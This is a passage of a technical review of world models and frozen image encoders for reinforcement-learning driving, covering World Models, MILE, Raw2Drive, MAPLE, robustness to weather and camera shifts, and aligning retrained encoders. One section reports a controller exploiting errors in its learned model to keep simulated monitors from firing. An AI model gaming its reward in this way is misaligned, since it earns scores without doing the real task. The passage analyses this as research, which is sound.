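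4. A controller learned to turn the 32 numbers and the 256 memory numbers into three actions with a single linear formula, $a_t = W[z_t\; h_t] + b$. This takes 288 × 3 + 3 = 867 weights.

Only the controller learned from the game's reward. Ha and Schmidhuber could have trained the VAE and the recurrent network together but found it more practical to train them separately, which took less than an hour for each on one graphics card.

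The controller had so few weights that it did not need a critic. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it with an evolution strategy, which used only the total score of each drive. Each set of weights in a population of 64 drove 16 tracks, and the next population was drawn from around the best. Separate training made the controller small, but it still took 1,800 generations, or about 1.8 million drives, to reach an average score of 900.

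| What the controller received | Controller weights | Score over 100 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Frame vector | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| Frame vector, with a hidden layer of 40 units | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| Frame vector and memory | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

With the frame vector alone, the car wobbled and ran off the track on sharp corners. A larger controller helped, but the smaller one with the memory did better, so the gain came from the information in the memory rather than extra weights. The spread between drives also fell from 251 points to 21, which suggests the memory mainly prevented bad drives.

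In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber present the recurrent network as a way to predict better in partially observable environments. Their experiment supports this, but it doesn't show that memory works better than simpler remedies, because they didn't test a controller that received several stacked frame vectors, or one that received the frame vector and the speed. The methods in their comparison that did stack frames scored between 591 and 652, but those methods used different learning algorithms.

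### What the VAE kept, and how the policy exploited the model

Ha and Schmidhuber reported that their VAE failed to reproduce the road tiles in the racing game, which earn points when the car covers them, although in a second game, a 3D shooter, it reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls in detail. This is the objective mismatch described in the previous section. Adding a memory cannot fix it, because the recurrent network learns only from the vectors that the VAE outputs. They suggested training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards, but noted that such a VAE might need retraining for every new task.

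Their other warning came from the shooter game, in which the player has to dodge fireballs from monsters across the room and scores one point for each time step survived, up to 2,100 steps or about a minute. For this game, the recurrent network also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next step, so it could replace the game. The controller chose an action and the network predicted the next vector, with no need to draw an image. A chain of such predicted steps is called a rollout.

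In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters in the model from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, some movements made it vanish. These tricks don't work in the real game, because the model is only an approximation, and a controller trained for high scores will find errors that raise its score. Ha and Schmidhuber add that giving the controller the network's entire memory makes these errors easier to find.

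To address this, they made the model less predictable by raising its temperature, $\tau$, which controls how much randomness goes into drawing the next vector.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

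At a temperature of 0.10, the model is almost deterministic, and the monsters in it never fire. The controller trained at that temperature nearly reached the maximum score in the model but survived only 193 steps in the real game, fewer than the 210 of a random policy. At 1.15, the tricks no longer worked reliably, and the controller did better in the real game than in the model. But Ha and Schmidhuber could only find the best temperature by testing in the real game, because the highest score in the model came at 0.10, which gave the worst controller.

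The problem doesn't depend on the game. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it for driving systems that use a world model to compare possible manoeuvres. These systems pick the manoeuvre with the highest predicted value, so they tend to pick one that the model overrates. Suppose 100 manoeuvres are equally good and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 predictions will then be about 2.5 too high on average. With 500 manoeuvres it will be about 3 too high, so comparing more manoeuvres increases the error.

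### From the racing game to CARLA

*Vision-Based Autonomous Driving* (Baheri, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2020) applied the three-part design in the CARLA driving simulator. A VAE compressed each 128×128 frame into 128 numbers, and a recurrent network kept another 256. An evolutionary algorithm trained a one-layer controller to turn both into steering, acceleration and braking. The VAE and the recurrent network learned from five hours of human driving in one town.

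Baheri and colleagues tested only the simplest task of the 2017 CARLA benchmark, reaching a goal straight ahead. The car succeeded in 98% of episodes in a new town and 88% when the weather was also new, compared with 74% and 68% for the original reinforcement learning baseline. However, driving straight requires little memory, and they did not test a version without it. They also compare their five hours of data with the baseline's 12 days of driving, which seems too favorable to their method. Their reward depends on the distance to the goal and whether the car is on the pavement. The recurrent network predicts neither, so evolving the controller must have taken further driving in CARLA that the five hours don't include. They expected the VAE's vector to be too limited for harder tasks and proposed adding affordances.

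*Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILE, a much larger recurrent model. It takes one 600×960 camera image at a time, with the measured speed and a small route map, so it combines two of the three remedies. The current state is a vector of 512 numbers, which MILE estimates twice at each step. The prior estimate uses only the memory, and the posterior also uses the new camera frame. One part of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which trains the memory to predict what the camera will show next. Other parts train decoders to produce the camera image, a labelled overhead map that includes the colour of traffic lights, and an expert driver's next action.

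The policy learned by imitating 32 hours of that expert's driving, without any reward. In an unfamiliar town and weather, MILE had a driving score of 61.1 out of 100. This score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. The best earlier system scored 46.5 and the expert 88.4.

Much of this success came without the memory, since a version that used only a single frame scored 59.6, a gap of 1.5 points that is smaller than the variation between runs. The memory made a clearer difference to the cumulative reward, which also counts how well the car keeps to the lane centre and to a suitable speed. The reward was 7,621 with the memory and 6,630 without it. When Hu and colleagues added random noise to the memory during driving, the driving score fell to 48.8. This shows that the policy relied on its memory, but not that the memory was useful, because a policy can come to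 depend on an input it could have managed without.

Faster computation is a better argument for memory. MILE makes 6.2 updates a second when it recomputes its state from the last 12 frames at every step, and 43 when it updates the state it already has. The car drove about equally well both ways. Hu and colleagues also found that the car could drive with the camera input off up to 30% of the time, using the model's predictions instead, without driving worse.

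A recurrent model seems to need a compact state. When Hu and colleagues replaced the 512 numbers with a grid of about 147,000, the reward fell from 7,532 to 3,794 with continuous updating. Mohammed and colleagues found the opposite for frozen encoders, where a larger grid of features gave better driving. The results probably differ because a world model has to predict every number in its state, whereas an ordinary policy can ignore irrelevant ones.

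### Learning to drive inside the model

MILE learned by imitation. More recent driving systems train the policy by reinforcement learning on the model's predictions, as Ha and Schmidhuber did for the shooter.

*Raw2Drive* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses two world models. The first receives the simulator's exact, labelled overhead map and predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode continues. The second receives images from several cameras and motion-sensor readings, and learns to predict the next state and decode it into the same kind of map. During policy training, the policy chooses an action based on the camera model's state, both models predict the next state from that action, and the first model supplies the reward.

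This works only if the two models' states stay close, so the training loss pulls the camera model's states towards those of the exact model. Part of each state is drawn at random, and separate draws would soon lead the two models to predict different futures. Yang and colleagues therefore draw once, from the camera model, and use the result in both.

Yang and colleagues tested versions of a driving system that aligns its camera model with a second model, running each version three times on ten difficult CARLA routes. The full system had a driving score of 83.5. The score was 36.4 with only the encoders' outputs aligned and 0 with no alignment. Making the camera model predict the reward as well lowered the full system's score to 46.6, which Yang and colleagues explain by noting that two nearly identical frames can have very different rewards. Khan and colleagues suspected the same cause when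 their car failed to learn left turns beside a barrier.

On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 short routes with one difficult situation each, the camera policy scored 71.4 and completed 50% of the routes successfully. The imitation systems in the comparison scored at most 64.2 and succeeded on at most 35%. An expert policy that received the exact state scored 91.9 and succeeded on 85%. On CARLA's official routes of 7 to 10 kilometres, the camera policy scored only about 4, while the expert scored 43.8 and 56.8. Yang and colleagues reasonably object that this score accumulates penalties along the route and that one blocked road ends the test, but the expert was scored the same way, so the scoring rule does not account for most of the gap.

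*MAPLE* (Yasarla, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) predicts other road users individually. It builds on a model with 1.5 billion weights that takes in images and text. The system represents the car and each nearby road user as a latent token, a short list of numbers that encodes details such as position, speed and the state of the relevant traffic light. The model predicts all the tokens one step ahead, decodes them into paths, feeds the result back in and repeats this for eight steps. Vehicles likely to interact with the car have their own planners, so they react to what it does.

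The policy first learns to imitate recorded paths over these eight-step rollouts. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for making progress, avoiding collisions and leaving enough time to avoid them. Another reward encourages the planners for other vehicles to behave differently from one another, so the car meets both timid and pushy drivers. The algorithm starts a group of rollouts from the same situation and makes a rollout's actions more likely if the rollout scored above the group's average. None of this training uses a simulator, although the recordings came from one, CARLA. At test time, the system drives without rollouts.

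| Training, each row adding to the one above | Bench2Drive driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no rollouts | 68.1 | 51.9% |
| Learning to predict the next state | 70.4 | 54.3% |
| Imitation over eight-step rollouts | 77.5 | 57.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, controlling only the car | 80.4 | 59.8% |
| Reactive traffic with several planners and the diversity reward | 85.2 | 67.5% |

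Imitation over several predicted steps, before any reinforcement learning, gave the largest gain, 7.1 points. Reinforcement learning with the car alone added 2.9 points, and reactive, varied traffic added another 4.8. Extra training on the shape of the path and a different low-level controller raised the score to 88.3, the highest in the comparison. DiffRefiner, which learned only from recorded driving, scored 87.1 and completed slightly more routes. The table is therefore good evidence that rollouts improved this model, but weaker evidence that a policy has to train in a latent simulator to drive this well.

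The reward for avoiding collisions also depends on paths that the model predicts, so the policy could in principle exploit the model's errors, as the controller in the shooter did. The final test ran in CARLA, where exploiting those errors would fail, and the high score suggests that this was not a serious problem there. However, Yasarla and colleagues expect their rollouts to be less accurate where very precise vehicle dynamics matter.

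*DreamerAD* (2026) applies the same idea to NAVSIM's recordings of real driving. It sped up the world model's predictions 80-fold, which made it practical to train a policy on them, and the policy scored 87.7 on the benchmark's second version. The paper describes this as closed-loop planning, but other road users in NAVSIM do not react to the car, so NAVSIM is a weaker test than Bench2Drive.

### Where the predictions go wrong

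Errors grow as a rollout gets longer, because each step starts from the previous prediction. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) measured this by starting the model from 512 recorded drives and giving it the same actions the car had taken. The predictions stayed close to the real drive for short rollouts and then drifted away. The model also predicted very bad rewards, such as those for collisions, more often than they occurred. Rollouts of moderate length produced the best policies, because shorter ones added less training data and longer ones led to wrong estimates of how good the policy's actions were.

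Models trained on recordings of careful driving make the opposite error. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two large video models, Vista and GEM, on dashcam clips that start between half a second and two seconds before a real crash. The models often predicted that nothing would happen. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings used to train such models, and almost all of them end safely. *StressDream* (2026) shows an example from a model trained without collisions, in which the other vehicle disappeared from the predicted video as the two vehicles were about to collide. A policy trained in such a model could learn that driving into other cars is harmless, just as the controller in the shooter learned that it could put out fireballs.

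In both studies, training on collisions helped. The survivorship study added 6,194 clips of real crashes to ordinary driving data and gave errors on other road users more weight in the loss. The new model predicted collisions more faithfully, with few false alarms in routine driving. In 200 NAVSIM scenes where only one of two planned paths was good, it also chose the better path more reliably than Vista did.

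Information can also fade during a rollout even when the encoder has captured it. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, trained a world model in CARLA with the same prior and posterior as MILE, then trained a small network to detect obstacles from the model's state. Given one state with an obstacle and one without, the network gave the obstacle state the higher score 85% of the time when the states included the current camera frame, compared with 50% for guessing. This fell to 79% after one predicted step and 71% after 15 steps.

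The car in this experiment chose its actions by comparing 15-step rollouts. It avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their positions, and none when it had to rely on the model's state. Part of the decline in the detector's score could be an artefact, because Kwon and colleagues trained the detector only on states that included a camera frame. They also trained just one model, and removing the obstacle positions meant removing several other aids. Still, an encoder can evidently pass on enough information to detect an obstacle now but too little for the planner to steer around it.

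The model's uncertainty estimate did not reveal that the obstacle had been lost. Kwon and colleagues trained five networks to predict the next state and measured how much they disagreed, since high disagreement commonly indicates that a model is outside its experience. Disagreement was no better than chance at telling rollouts with obstacles from those without, because all five networks lost the obstacle in the same way. *InDRiVE*, which explores by seeking such disagreement, might miss similar gaps.

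Qu and colleagues instead fill the gaps deliberately. In simulation, they let half-trained policies drive until they crash, and add disturbances that a good driver could recover from. At every step, an expert policy labels what the car should have done and how good its situation was. The world model thus learns what mistakes lead to. A separate part of it learns to predict the probability of a collision, and is constrained so that braking harder never raises the predicted risk. The planner subtracts a limited penalty for that risk from the predicted return of each manoeuvre. While the car drives, the model keeps learning from the situations its planner leads the car into.

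This system completed an average of 95% of the distance on the routes of CARLA's public leaderboard, more than any other method in the comparison. Its input was the simulator's exact overhead view, so although the test shows that a planner can benefit from staged failures, it does not show that a camera encoder would keep the details needed to predict them.

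## What happens when the images change, or the encoder does?

A frozen encoder outputs a vector for any image, and the policy acts on it as usual, even if the image is unlike any the encoder was trained on. Nothing in the pipeline flags the difference. Distribution shift is the term for a gap between the training images and those encountered in use. Fog or a new city can cause it, but it appears much earlier when the encoder is trained separately from the policy, because the policy's own driving takes the camera to views missing from the encoder's training images.

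### Off-centre views

Toromanoff and colleagues recorded their encoder's training frames while CARLA's autopilot drove. The autopilot always stays in the middle of the lane, but a policy that has just started learning does not. Suppose the camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 288 pixels wide, and the lane markings are 2 metres either side of the lane's centre. On a straight road, the markings 10 metres ahead appear about 29 pixels from the middle of the image in every autopilot frame. If the car drifts a metre to the right, the right-hand marking moves to about 14 pixels from the middle and the left-hand one to about 43. The training data for an encoder trained only on autopilot frames contains no examples of this off-centre view.

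The labels have the same gap. One part of the encoder's loss trains it to predict the car's distance from the lane centre, which is always zero on autopilot frames. A network can minimise that part by outputting zero for every image, so it doesn't train the encoder to record the offset in the vector. The offset is the information the policy most needs once the car has left the centre.

This is why Toromanoff and colleagues moved the camera around the car during recording. They call this "mandatory" for good performance and describe the policy as poor without it, but give no figure. Khan and colleagues instead recorded random driving, which contains plenty of mistakes but probably few views from the stretches of road that only a competent policy reaches. Engineers could also collect new frames with the trained policy and retrain the encoder on them, but the old policy may be unable to use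 the new encoder's vectors, even if the new encoder is better.

### A new town

Toromanoff and colleagues also tested their car in two towns it had never driven in. Traffic lights stand in different places in American-style and European-style towns. The figures are the share of intersections the car crossed successfully.

| Towns used in training | Unseen European-style town | Unseen American-style town |
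|---|---|---|
| One American-style town | 2.4% | 42.6% |
| Three towns, one of them European-style | 58.4% | 36.2% |

The agent trained in a single American-style town failed almost completely in the European-style one. It also did much worse in the unseen American-style town than in its training town, which Toromanoff and colleagues considered the hardest available and where the best single-town agents crossed about 75% of intersections. Training in three towns fixed the failure in the European-style town but made no clear difference in the unseen American-style one, where the six-point change was about the size of the variation between runs. The comparison doesn't separate the encoder's share of the failure from the policy's, because the policy had never had to stop for a European traffic light either.

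Training on varied images seems to help mainly with the kinds of variation included in training. In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on a top-down car-racing game with green, red and yellow backgrounds. It scored 839 on green and 900 on red, about as well as agents trained on one colour, but failed on a background colour that was not in its training.

### Fog, snow and a lower camera

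The most detailed measurements of how weather and camera changes affect performance come from tests of planners that learn from recorded driving without reinforcement learning. Researchers test these planners on recordings, so a bad plan doesn't change where the car goes. They usually measure the average distance between the planned and recorded paths, and the share of plans that would have hit something.

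Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, added severe artificial fog, snow, brightness changes and pixel noise to nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. The well-known planner UniAD had a collision rate of 0.29% on clean images. Fog and brightness changes barely affected it (0.32% and 0.33%), while snow and noise more than tripled it (0.97% and 0.95%). Other planners reacted differently. For example, fog raised ST-P3's collision rate from 1.61% to 5.38%.

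Fang and colleagues then let the planners adapt while running. At each frame, their method compares the car's actual position with the one the planner had predicted for that moment. It adjusts a few normalisation weights, which rescale the signals inside the network, to shrink the gap and make the perception outputs less uncertain. It keeps an adjustment only if the gap shrinks. The method changes about one weight in 10,000 and takes 20 milliseconds per frame. Under heavy noise, it recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collisions, averaged over six planners.

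This correction signal is probably stronger in the test than it would be on the road. A human was driving in the recordings, so the car's actual position shows what a good driver did. If the planner were in control, the car would follow the planner's bad path, and its position would largely match the prediction. Fang and colleagues report a closed-loop case in CARLA where the adapted planner avoided a sideswipe, but one case is little evidence of how often that would happen.

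Moving the camera can worsen a planner's performance more than bad weather does. *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors* (Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on nuScenes scenes re-rendered from other camera positions. With the original cameras, the planner World4Drive had an average path error of 0.48 metres. The error rose to 1.06 metres when the cameras were a metre higher, 5.01 when they were 0.7 metres lower and 7.10 when they were a metre further forward. VR-Drive, which had trained on rendered views from many positions, had an error of 0.60 metres with the original cameras and 0.72 at worst.

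Hashimoto and colleagues traced much of the damage in their own version of World4Drive to the 3D position of every pixel, which the network receives along with the image. These positions are calculated from the camera's mounting position, and moving the cameras forward pushed them outside their training range. When Hashimoto and colleagues kept the new images but calculated the positions as if the cameras had never moved, the error fell from 6.61 metres to 0.51, because the positions, though wrong, were back in the range the network had been trained on.

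Path error is a weak measure of driving, though. In the same comparison, the planner with the lowest error, 0.29 metres, used only the car's own motion and no camera images, so its error stayed the same under every camera change.

### Are semantic vectors immune?

Khan and colleagues expected segmentation labels to keep changes in weather from affecting the policy. The same argument applies to moving from simulator to road. If the encoder produces the same output for a rendered street and a real one, the policy can't tell them apart, and what it learned in the simulator should carry over. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *A Versatile and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Driving*, call such an output "domain-agnostic".

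The encoder is itself a network trained on images, so even if it was trained with labels, it can mislabel scenes when the images change. *Autonomous Driving in Reality with Reinforcement Learning and Image Translation* (2018), an early attempt to carry a simulator-trained policy to real scenes through segmentation, concluded that segmentation quality limited its performance. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, measured the effect on the encoder. They trained one on labelled overhead maps from nuScenes and then showed it images from CARLA, with the simulated sensors arranged to resemble the real ones. Its mean overlap with the correct labels, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.501 to 0.178. A similar encoder trained to detect objects fell from 0.466 to 0.011 on a different accuracy measure.

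Wang and colleagues tested the whole pipeline. A segmentation network marks every pixel as drivable, drivable after a lane change, or not drivable, and finds the lane boundaries. A policy trained in CARLA with an actor-critic method receives this labelled picture and the car's speed. For the test, they simultaneously switched the simulator's rendering from coarse to photo-realistic, varied the car's size and mass, and used a town held back from training. The table gives the average distance in metres between interventions.

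| What the policy receives | How it learned | Training conditions | Test conditions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | Imitation | 134.6 | 16.2 | −88% |
| Camera image | Reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 0.4 | −98% |
| Test image redrawn in the simulator's style | Imitation | 134.6 | 46.7 | −65% |
| Test image redrawn in the simulator's style | Reinforcement learning | 24.9 | 5.3 | −79% |
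| Segmented image | Imitation | 306.6 | 180.9 | −41% |
| Segmented image | Reinforcement learning | 449.4 | 332.6 | −26% |

The segmented image transferred far better than the alternatives, but the distance driven still fell by a quarter. Because all three conditions changed at once, it's impossible to tell how much of the loss came from the images. The two policies that received segmented images lost different amounts of distance, so the encoder's robustness can't fully explain the results.

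Wang and colleagues then put the system on a small unmanned ground vehicle with one front camera. It drove more than 1,100 metres of straight road by day and 1,300 by night, and 215 metres of turns, with no intervention. It had more trouble with obstacles. Starting from rest five metres from an obstacle, it got past in 75% of trials and averaged 34.5 metres between interventions. The imitation version, which used the same segmentation, got past in 17% and averaged 4.1 metres.

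### What the road tests add

Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, tested ten versions of a driving system on nine routes, in more than 400 drives with a full-size car at 15 to 30 km/h. The policy learned in CARLA and controlled only the steering. It received the camera image and a segmentation of that image into road, road markings and everything else. The segmentation network had trained on both real and simulated images.

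The version that received only the segmentation, without raw colours that might mislead the policy, did slightly worse than the baseline. The difference is small and the road tests were noisy, so this is mild evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that segmentation alone is safer. Variety in training mattered more. The standard versions trained with ten weather settings, two levels of rendering quality, and random noise, blur and brightness. A version trained with fewer of these variations learned faster in the simulator but was the worst of the ten versions on the road. Among policies that drove decently, simulator scores were a poor guide to performance in the real car.

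The first training towns had only double lines on the road, and policies trained there did not respond to single lines in real footage. Perfect labels would not have prevented this, because single and double lines have the same class, road marking, but different shapes. Osiński and colleagues fixed the problem by building new maps with single lines.

*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving policy without any images. The policy trained for a billion steps on 3,800 artificial maps whose cells are drivable, semi-drivable (such as tall grass) or blocked. On a real vehicle, a separate network turns camera images and laser scans into the same kind of map. The policy drove two vehicles around a 3-kilometre test track with hairpins, obstacles and off-road sections, reaching 33.6 km/h and covering 17.3 kilometres in total without a human intervening.

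The total would have been 18 kilometres if the second vehicle had finished its last lap. It was driving in the evening in the rain, and the map network made a narrow gap look narrower than on the lap before. The vehicle stopped in front of the gap, although it had already driven through it. Stopping was sensible given the policy's input, which had changed with the weather.

Steinecker and colleagues also measured how much the maps matter in ordinary driving. They drove both vehicles over the same simple 1.8-kilometre track, first with each vehicle's own map and then with identical maps taken from a survey of the track. With identical maps, the average difference in speed between the vehicles fell from 0.317 to 0.150 m/s, and the average distance between their paths fell from 12.4 to 7.8 centimetres. Roughly half the difference in speed therefore came from the vehicles perceiving the same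 road differently.

The remaining problems came from the vehicles themselves, and a good map does not solve them. When Steinecker and colleagues sent the policy's commands straight to the car, the car sometimes swung from side to side, and in one run it missed the first curve. In the working system, the policy drives a simulated car, and an ordinary controller makes the real car follow the simulated one.

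Segmentation still needs labelled images, preferably including real ones. *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Seg* (2022) avoids real images by training the segmentation network on heavily randomised simulator scenes, in the hope that a real landscape will look like another variation of them. Whether this works depends on the randomisation, much as it did for Osiński's car.

### A new encoder with the same skill

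Engineers will want to retrain an encoder after collecting better data or changing a camera. Even if the new encoder is at least as good as the old one, the old policy may not work with it.

This is because the VAE loss doesn't determine the order or signs of the vector's entries. With the usual bell-curve reference, its second term adds up one penalty per entry, and each penalty depends only on $\mu_j^2$ and $\sigma_j^2$. The sum therefore stays the same if the new encoder swaps two entries or flips the sign of one. If the new decoder undoes the change, the reconstruction is identical too, so both networks have the same loss.

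The same holds in principle for any rotation $R$ of the vector. If an image's code has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread of the $k$ entries and how they vary together, the rotated code has mean $R\mu$ and covariance $R\Sigma R^\top$, and

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma + \lVert\mu\rVert^2 - \ln\det\Sigma - k\right)$$

is unchanged, because rotation alters neither lengths, nor the trace, nor the determinant. An ordinary VAE has a little less freedom than this. It outputs a separate $\sigma$ for each entry, so it can't represent a code whose entries vary together, and a rotation that mixes entries with different spreads produces exactly that. For the usual VAE the argument is therefore exact only for reordering and sign changes. For a vector of 64 numbers, those alone give about $10^{108}$ equally good arrangements. The random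 starting weights and the order of the training data decide which one comes out.

An encoder trained on segmentation, without the second term, has even more freedom, because its decoder can undo any invertible mixing or rescaling of the vector's entries. Starting the new training from the old weights should keep the arrangement closer to the original, but the loss does not penalize departures from it.

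A policy with two inputs shows the consequence. Suppose an encoder that takes several frames outputs the lane offset as $z_1$, where 1 means half a metre to the right of centre, and the speed as $z_2$, where 0 means 30 km/h and each unit is 10 km/h. The policy has learned

$$\text{steering} = -0.4\,z_1, \qquad \text{throttle} = 0.3 - 0.2\,z_2$$

with positive steering to the right. The car is a quarter of a metre left of centre at 45 km/h, so the vector is (−0.5, 1.5). The policy steers at +0.2, gently back towards the centre, and sets the throttle to 0.

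Now an engineer retrains the encoder, and the two entries come out swapped. The same scene gives (1.5, −0.5). The policy sets the steering to −0.6, hard to the left, and the throttle to 0.4. The car accelerates out of its lane, although the new encoder encodes both facts perfectly and its reconstructions look as good as before.

### How much an update costs

Li, Xiao and colleagues measured this effect with RAMBLE, the CARLA system. They retrained its encoder on the same data from different random starting weights. The new encoder was about as accurate as the old one, with a mean overlap of 0.586 against 0.593. When they connected the old decoder to the new encoder, the overlap fell to 0.203.

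They then drove with the old policy and the new encoder, which differed from the original only in its random initialization. The task was a right turn without traffic lights, followed by a merge into dense traffic, on a route of about 300 metres. With the new encoder, the driving score fell from 98.58 out of 100 to 34.91, and the car covered 54% of the route on average.

Li, Xiao and colleagues compared four repairs. The obvious ones are to retrain everything after the encoder, or to fine-tune it from its old weights. The other two leave the policy alone and insert a small alignment layer that converts new vectors into the old format. The linear version runs both encoders on the same 2,048 moments and finds the matrix $A$ and offset $b$ that minimise

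$$\sum_i \big\lVert A\,z^{\text{new}}_i + b - z^{\text{old}}_i \big\rVert^2$$

which a computer solves directly, with no gradual training. For the swapped example, $A$ is the matrix that exchanges the two entries, and the policy steers at +0.2 again. The convolutional version applies one small set of weights to the 32 channels at every position of a feature grid, and learns them from segmentation labels passed through the old decoder.

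| What changed in the encoder | No repair | Policy retrained | Policy fine-tuned | Linear layer | Convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 34.91 | 99.12 | 96.24 | 96.00 | 98.51 |
| Number and position of sensors | 15.31 | 97.56 | 97.97 | 43.79 | 91.19 |
| Training on nuScenes instead of CARLA | 34.76 | 35.10 | 31.35 | 35.63 | 89.88 |

A linear layer almost fully corrected for the change of starting weights, as expected if the two encoders hold the same information in a different arrangement. For the change of sensors, retraining took 22 hours and 70,000 steps of new driving in the simulator. The linear layer took about a minute and the convolutional one 55 minutes, and neither needed any new driving.

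The last row is odd because a layer with about a thousand weights recovered most of the score, while retraining the whole policy recovered nothing. Li, Xiao and colleagues conclude that adapting the policy cannot resolve such a large mismatch. But if such a small layer can make the information usable, a full policy network could in principle learn the same conversion. A likelier explanation is that the layer learned from labels for every part of the overhead map, while the policy had only the reward. The weakness of reward as a training signal also led Toromanoff and colleagues to train their encoder on labels.

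Training on labels may also explain why the convolutional layer beat the linear one. The two clearly differed in training, since the linear layer was trained to match old vectors and the convolutional layer was trained to produce correct maps. Li, Xiao and colleagues credit the convolutional layer's greater expressiveness, but a convolution that processes one position at a time is itself linear.

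All the driving scores come from one type of scenario, which has no traffic lights, so the experiment can't show whether the vectors preserve a light's colour.

### Making encoders interchangeable

R3L takes a different route and gives the policy a format that rotations can't disturb. Ricciardi and colleagues pick a set of reference frames, called anchors. Instead of the vector $x$, the policy receives the cosine of the angle between $x$ and each anchor's vector:

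$$z = \big[\cos(x, a_1),\; \cos(x, a_2),\; \dots,\; \cos(x, a_d)\big]$$

If a new encoder swaps the entries of its vectors or rotates the vectors, the anchor vectors change in the same way, so the angles between scenes and anchors stay the same. In the lane example, an anchor frame with the vector (1, 0) has a cosine of −0.32 with the scene vector (−0.5, 1.5). After the swap, the anchor becomes (0, 1) and the scene (1.5, −0.5), and the cosine is still −0.32. However, cosines do not depend on the length of the vectors, so (−0.5, 1.5) and (−1, 3) give the same list of cosines, although the second car is twice as far from the centre and going 15 km/h faster.

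Ricciardi and colleagues trained the encoder and policy together, so the anchors' vectors kept changing during training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which restates the method, describes how this drift amplifies the instability of reinforcement learning. R3L counters the drift by averaging each anchor's vector over time. The vectors would not change with a frozen encoder, so R3L should suit separate training better than the joint training its inventors tested.

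The policy still has to be trained on the angles from the start. A later method, SAPS, works with existing policies. It uses the anchors to calculate a conversion from one encoder's vectors to another's, much like the linear layer above. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) tests both methods in the racing game by joining encoders and policies that had never been trained together.

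| Encoder | Policy | Joined directly | R3L | SAPS | Ordinary agent trained for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green background | Green background, different random start | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| Red background | Green background | 157 | 810 | 859 | 854 |
| Zoomed-out view | Green background | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |
| Green background | Slow driving | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |

As in CARLA, the first row shows that two agents that differ only in their random start can't exchange parts. Both methods recover most of the performance lost to a change of colour. A change of camera view reduces performance more, and the slow-driving results vary widely between runs. Reusing parts also saves training time. For four views and four tasks, Ricciardi and colleagues needed 13 hours to train agents that covered each view and each task once, compared with 52 hours for all sixteen combinations.

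All these methods need pairs of frames that show both encoders the same situation. In the game, Ricciardi and colleagues replayed identical actions in both versions or recoloured the pixels. A real drive can't be replayed in different weather. When only the encoder changes, engineers can easily get the pairs by running both encoders on the same recorded drive, so alignment looks most practical in this case.

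However, close vectors do not guarantee good control. SAPS also brought matching frames close together in a spacecraft-landing game, with average cosines between 0.92 and 0.99 across the two games. But the joined agents scored 19 in the landing game, while an agent trained as a whole scored 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that a small error in the vector can ruin a landing. Merging into traffic could be as sensitive to small errors, so an aligned system needs its own driving tests before anyone relies on it.

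An alignment layer also limits what an update can achieve, because the old policy learned to use only what the old vector contained. If the new encoder can recognise an open car door and the old one could not, the layer cannot pass on that information in a form the policy can use, and the car will drive as it did before until someone retrains the policy.

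## Does it help to let the driving reward shape the encoder?

A separately trained encoder can lose a traffic light, and it can also keep irrelevant details. If it is trained to reconstruct the image, or to predict everything predictable in it, part of the vector will describe clouds, buildings and shadows. The policy can learn to ignore those entries, but only from experience, and a small sample can mislead it. Suppose one entry tracks cloud cover and, by chance, the car crashes in four of its first five cloudy episodes and in one of its first five sunny ones. The critic will lower its estimates of future reward whenever that entry is high, and the car may brake unnecessarily in cloudy weather until more driving corrects the mistake.

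The reward could help the encoder ignore irrelevant details, because a car that keeps its lane gets the same reward whatever the sky looks like. In joint training, the signal that trains the policy also updates the encoder's weights. In principle, the encoder can then learn to discard clouds and keep brake lights without labels for either. Researchers have tried this by adding a reward-based loss and by training the encoder directly on the critic's errors.

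### Distances measured in reward

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning Without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) argues that most of what a car's camera records is irrelevant to driving. Its method, deep bisimulation for control, builds on an older definition of equivalent states. Two states are bisimilar if they give the same reward now and lead, with the same probabilities, to states that are themselves bisimilar. A state with a dark wall to the right of the car and a state with a bright truck in the same place are bisimilar if the car would earn the same rewards in both.

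Exact equivalence is rare, so the method works with distances. It draws two scenes $i$ and $j$ from the replay buffer and trains the encoder to lower

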